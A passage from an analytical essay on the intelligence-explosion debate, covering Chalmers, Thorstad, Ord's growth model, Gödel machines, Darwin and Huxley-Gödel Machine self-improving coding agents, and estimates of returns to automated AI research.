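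The question was still open in late November 2026, but AI had made rapid progress on related ones. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that this raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. His confidence had been 97% until the same two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow some NP-complete problems must be. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

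Such a proof would do little to support McDermott's objection. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute also expected P ≠ NP, but replied that an intelligence explosion requires a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people, not one that solves NP-complete problems quickly. People have no fast general method for these problems either, so a machine could be far better than us at science or engineering and still lack one. Muehlhauser reported that he had sent McDermott this rebuttal and that McDermott agreed with it. Muehlhauser accepted that it left other parts of McDermott's paper unanswered. One was the complaint that Chalmers had not shown existing methods to be extendible enough.

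Chalmers answered that he needs very little extendibility, because he relies on it only for the step from AI to AI+. After that, he expects increasingly intelligent systems to invent new methods, so no single method has to work for every step.

He also argued that a limit on algorithms would not prevent something close to a singularity. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thought such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Doing five years of thinking in a second requires a speed-up of about 160 million times, or between 27 and 28 doublings, as well as hundreds of copies of the mind. The example is convincing for work that is mostly thinking, but the Manhattan Project also built reactors and uranium plants and waited for experimental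 results, and a faster mind would have to wait for these too.

### Do better designers keep producing better designers?

Because McDermott gave up the argument from P versus NP, his remaining dispute with Chalmers is about the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent designer can produce a correspondingly more intelligent system. Chalmers admitted that he had no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible, but he thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting the possibilities of computation. That is a good reason to expect intelligence far above ours to be possible, but machines could still make smaller and smaller gains as they approach it.

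In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such limits probably would stop an intelligence explosion. He criticizes Chalmers's main example, the difference between Turing and an average person, because it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer, so the example doesn't show that intelligence made the difference.

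Thorstad's evidence comes largely from other fields of research. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they were approving less than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad thinks good ideas become harder to find in almost every field, and that even a slow decline in research productivity would have a large effect over many generations of AI.

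A simple calculation supports him. If the first generation gains 10% and each later percentage gain is nine tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence never reaches 2.7 times the human level, whereas steady gains of 10% would eventually take it past any level.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If that pattern holds, exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth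 in computing power.

This argument, like Hutter's chess example, depends on the choice of scale. A 33-million-fold increase is 25 doublings, and 25 steps up a scale of intelligence sounds much less absurd. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 to about 100 to 1, so a program whose rating rises steadily improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks anyone who predicts huge multiples of human intelligence to say what they are multiplying and why more of it would make a better designer.

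He also suspects that some basic algorithms are close to the best possible, because mathematicians have worked on them for so long. Aaronson describes a result about one such algorithm, the standard method for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The method dates from the 1960s and takes about N log N steps for N data points. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that roughly N√(log N) steps are enough, for a standard type of calculation, and that no method of that type can do substantially better. Sixty years of work had therefore not reached the limit, but for a million data points the formulas differ by a factor of only four or five, and the true saving depends on constants they leave out. Thorstad was nearly right about this algorithm, but we can't infer from its limit how much better the design or training of an AI system could become.

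The best answer to Thorstad is that progress can accelerate even while ideas become harder to find. By declining research productivity he means that a fixed amount of research yields less and less progress. In an intelligence explosion the amount of research is not fixed, because each improvement in AI also increases the supply of researchers. Ord explains how this works with a model from the economics of growth:

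dA/dt = k Lᵃ A¹⁻ᵇ

A is the efficiency of AI software, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The exponent a is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent b is positive and represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If L stays fixed, A grows more slowly than an exponential. But if AIs do the research, the labour available is the computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Substituting this gives:

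dA/dt = k Cᵃ A¹⁺ᵃ⁻ᵇ

When a is greater than b, the exponent of A is greater than 1 and growth is faster than exponential, even with a fixed stock of computers. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, for example, the exponent is 0.5 with a fixed research staff and 1.3 with AI researchers. Moore's law is a partial example of this effect. Research productivity fell by a factor of 18, but the number of transistors kept growing exponentially because the industry paid for much more research. In Ord's model, the AI itself does the additional research.

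The model is an answer to the objection from harder ideas, but it does not establish the proportionality thesis, because A measures efficiency. As A rises, the same computers do more work of the same quality. Ord calls this a labour explosion and notes that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He considers the model something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent. Hutter's question about speed and Chalmers's imaginary Manhattan Project remain relevant because a vast amount of human-level research might or might not lead to minds qualitatively better than ours.

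Thorstad's warning about bottlenecks also still holds. If nine tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Ord finds that such delays determine what type of explosion is possible. If each generation takes at least some fixed time, growth can't go to infinity within a finite time, however large the improvements. But if the generations shorten quickly enough, as in the halving series, even equal steps of δ are enough for it to do so. He expects faster-than-exponential growth to end once the generations can't get any shorter.

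Fixed delays would therefore rule out a singularity in Hutter's sense, which requires infinite change in finite time, but not necessarily one in Chalmers's sense. With one generation a year and a steady gain of 10%, machines would still pass 100 times human intelligence in 49 years. Whether the gain stays at 10% depends on how quickly the returns to AI research diminish as the AI improves.

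## Would a machine that rewrites itself keep getting better?

Schmidhuber and Heylighen disagreed about what happens when a machine improves itself. Schmidhuber had designed one that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful, and he thought AI research was nearly ready for an intelligence explosion. Heylighen expected such a machine to run out of improvements unless it kept learning from the world.

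### Rewriting by proof

Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine in 2003, in *Goedel Machines*. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose most famous proof uses a mathematical statement that refers to itself. The machine works like this:

1. Its designer writes a utility function, which specifies what the machine should maximize, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
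2. The designer also gives it axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings and its own starting program.
3. One part of the program works on the machine's ordinary tasks. Another part, the proof searcher, looks for rewrites of the program and for proofs about their effects.
4. When the searcher proves that making a certain rewrite now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search, the machine makes it. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

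The machine might find a better rewrite if it keeps searching, so a rewrite also has to be better than continuing to search. This is why Schmidhuber could prove that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", given its axioms and utility function. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever make one. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may be unable to prove that a useful rewrite is useful, and it will then ignore that rewrite.

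Schmidhuber's commentary also promotes HSEARCH, an algorithm that Hutter published in 2002. Given a precisely stated type of problem, HSEARCH spends part of its time searching for proofs that a program solves the problem within a stated time. It spends the rest running the fastest program it has found this way. Hutter proved that HSEARCH takes only slightly longer than the fastest program for which such a proof exists, plus a constant amount of time that doesn't depend on the size of the problem.

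A hypothetical example shows why this is no help in practice. Suppose the best program takes an hour, and the shortest proof that it works is 200 bits long. There are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ strings of that length. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them every second could need 1.6 × 10⁴² seconds, more than a trillion trillion times the age of the universe. HSEARCH would therefore take a little over an hour plus this search time. The search time is a constant, but it becomes negligible only for problems so large that the best program itself would take far longer.

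A Gödel machine could start with HSEARCH and replace it with something more practical, but it would first have to find a proof that the replacement was worthwhile. Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to assess the design fully. He advised caution about bold claims from researchers promoting their own frameworks, and was also wary because implementation lagged so far behind theory. He wanted evidence that a version capable of starting an intelligence explosion would be practical within a century.

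### Does feedback grow or settle?

In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on a rich exchange with the world, in which a creature acts, perceives the result and adjusts. A self-improving program confined to a computer gets little of this, however fast it runs.

Heylighen thought values had to come from such an exchange too. A system needs values to judge which problems are worth solving and which changes to itself are improvements, and he didn't believe a programmer could simply dictate them. The Gödel machine relies on its designer to specify its values in the first step.

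Heylighen argued that a system that feeds its output back into itself tends to settle down if it gets no new input. His example is a calculator on which someone keeps pressing the square root key. Starting from 100, it shows 10, then 3.16, then 1.78, and approaches 1. But this result depends on the key. If you start from 1.1 and keep squaring, you get 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59, 21.1 and 446, and the next number is almost 200,000. Neither calculator gets new input, so the lack of new input doesn't determine whether feedback settles down or explodes.

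Heylighen also imagined a compiler, a program that translates other programs into code a computer can run, improving its own code. It might speed itself up by a factor of 2, then 1.3, then 1.1. He invented these factors to illustrate shrinking returns, as McDermott did with his converging series. A compiler is also a convenient example because it applies the same techniques every time and soon has nothing left to optimize, whereas Chalmers's argument is about systems that would invent new techniques.

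Heylighen did expect intelligence beyond the human level, but from what he called the "Global Brain", a network of people, computers and other technologies that organizes itself and becomes more intelligent as a whole. In his account, the network is in contact with the world from the start, so nobody builds a superhuman mind in isolation.

Chalmers replied that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could give an AI a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or they could simulate its surroundings along with its brain, which would take more computing power. He found the point about values intriguing, but Heylighen's only argument for it was that values need a rich environment, so it doesn't count against an AI that has one. This answers Heylighen's claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible in principle. But Chalmers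 also concedes that the surroundings may matter, and providing them could be the slow and expensive part.

### Tests instead of proofs

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody could build a practical Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents arrived. Such an agent is a language model combined with ordinary software, often called a scaffold, that lets it use tools and carry out a task in many steps.

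Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement for proof, which they considered impossible in practice. Extra tools seem likely to help a coding agent, for instance, but a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another, so the only way to know whether a tool helps is to try it.

Their system starts with a single coding agent that has two simple tools, for running commands and editing files. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its test score. Low-scoring agents also stay in the archive, because a change that lowers the score at first can lead to a better one later.

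After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was tested on from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. The first agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

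To test whether self-improvement mattered, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains soon tapered off. This is modest evidence of real recursion, since the improved agents were better at producing further improvements than the first agent was.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) questioned how closely the two abilities go together by comparing agents' test scores with the scores of their best descendants. The correlations were only 0.27 to 0.44 for two earlier systems, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some high scorers had disappointing descendants, and some mediocre agents had successful ones. Scores from a small number of tasks are noisy, which weakens any correlation, but the result is still some evidence against the proportionality thesis, because a better coder was not reliably a better designer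 of coders.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent mainly by the pooled results of that agent and all its descendants. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it raised the score from 40% to 56.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% from the same start. That is a difference of only two tasks. The reduction in computing time is more impressive, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. A longer run on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The best agent also beat its ancestor, by 40.1% to 34.8%, on tasks from a related benchmark that were not used in the search.

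Wang and colleagues also proved that an agent that knew exactly how good its descendants would be could imitate a Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that searching for proofs takes no resources and that the machine can repeat its trials, which removes much of what made Schmidhuber's original problem hard. The real system can only estimate how good descendants would be, so none of his guarantees apply to it.

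Neither system changed the language model inside its agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine also couldn't change its rules for choosing parent agents and maintaining the archive. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that can also rewrite the way it improves itself. Without explicit instructions, its agents developed ways to measure their performance and pass on knowledge to later generations.

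Ord thinks an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold may improve somewhat, but is very unlikely to take off unless the model changes too. Heylighen makes a similar prediction for a closed loop. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their system would have kept improving in a longer run, and suggest letting a future version retrain its own model.

In February 2026, OpenAI declared that the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The gains on unfamiliar tasks suggest that the self-improving agents had learned more than the quirks of one benchmark. But the benchmark had served as their utility function, and its flaws lend some support to Heylighen's doubts about values that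 a designer writes down in advance.

### A mind made from text

Heylighen drew some of his evidence from the AI of his day. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it worked from stored documents and had no experience of the things they described. Robots, which did have to deal with the physical world, were clumsy.

Language models are a serious problem for the part of his argument about bodies. They learn largely from text, as Watson did, without first having a body or a childhood, yet they can write and repair software, which takes far more than looking up answers.

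Heylighen's broader point about contact with the world has held up better. The text came from billions of people with bodies, so the models acquired second-hand much of what he thought a program in a box would lack. Coding agents also get their own feedback by running programs and seeing whether they work. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. Progress may not have sped up as much where checking is harder.

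A system of people, text, models and automatic tests has something in common with the Global Brain. Unlike in Heylighen's picture, though, the people may become less and less necessary.

### How fast do the ideas run out?

Robots' clumsiness would matter less if AI could improve through software alone. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the stock of computers stayed fixed. Ord's growth model describes this feedback loop, in which better software supplies more research labour but ideas get harder to find.

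They measure the balance between these two effects with *r*, the number of times software doubles in capability each time the total research ever done on it doubles. In Ord's notation, *r* is a/b, so growth is faster than exponential when *r* is above 1.

To double the software once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, but twice as much research capacity is available to do it. The time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next ones go like this:

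| *r* | Change in time per doubling | First four doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 2 | 30, 60, 120, 240 |
| 0.7 | × 1.35 | 30, 40, 54, 73 |
| 1 | × 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 2 | × 0.71 | 30, 21, 15, 11 |

If *r* is below 1, the process dies out, though not necessarily at once. With *r* at 0.7, software would still become about 30 times as capable in the first year. With *r* at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 102 days, so some limit outside the formula would have to end the growth.

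Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from the history of human research. For image recognition, they cite a central estimate of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other types of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. After allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, such as better scaffolds and new capabilities, their best guess is roughly 1 to 4.

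This range comes from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. Some of the progress may have come from running more and larger experiments, and each increase in scale may have made new easy discoveries possible. With the hardware fixed, both advantages would disappear. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both progress that soon dies out and an explosion. So much depends on this adjustment, which is a judgement, that I. J. Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion looks hard to defend.

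They do see ways around the bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if the best systems keep improving, experiments on small ones may become less informative.

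A public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible on standard hardware shows how much software can achieve at a fixed scale. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found a 31-fold speed-up between May 2024 and March 2026. A third of the later records came from newly invented ideas, compared with one of the first twenty, so the contestants hadn't run out of new ideas. But ideas imported from other research account for a factor of 6.7, and much of that research benefited from growing computing power.

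Training time is another obstacle, because a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson point out that AI could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They put the probability of an explosion through software alone at between 30% and 60%, assuming that AI can fully automate the research and that people don't intervene.

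Ord doubts that the time per generation can keep shrinking towards zero. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but improving a model's main training takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they are likely to run out of improvements first. He also warns that measuring *r* over a limited period can't show whether growth will explode, because the returns may change later. When the estimates lie on both sides of 1, even small errors could change the conclusion.

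There is little evidence that AI is already speeding up this research. In July 2026 METR (2026) described early trials in which it spent more than $10,000 running agents to optimize NanoGPT. It estimated their "expenditure horizon", a measure in dollars of how far such agents can take the work, at only $0 to $3,000. A month later METR (2026) reported that the public record of algorithmic optimization had not yet accelerated appreciably. METR found this puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple model had advanced the state of the art on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost.

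This may be partly because AI companies keep their best improvements private. METR notes that the companies have often announced efficiency gains found with their own AI tools, and a public record would miss many of these. We also can't infer much about *r* from the slow start, because Eth and Davidson's forecast begins only when AI can do all the research, and people were still doing much of it in the period METR studied.
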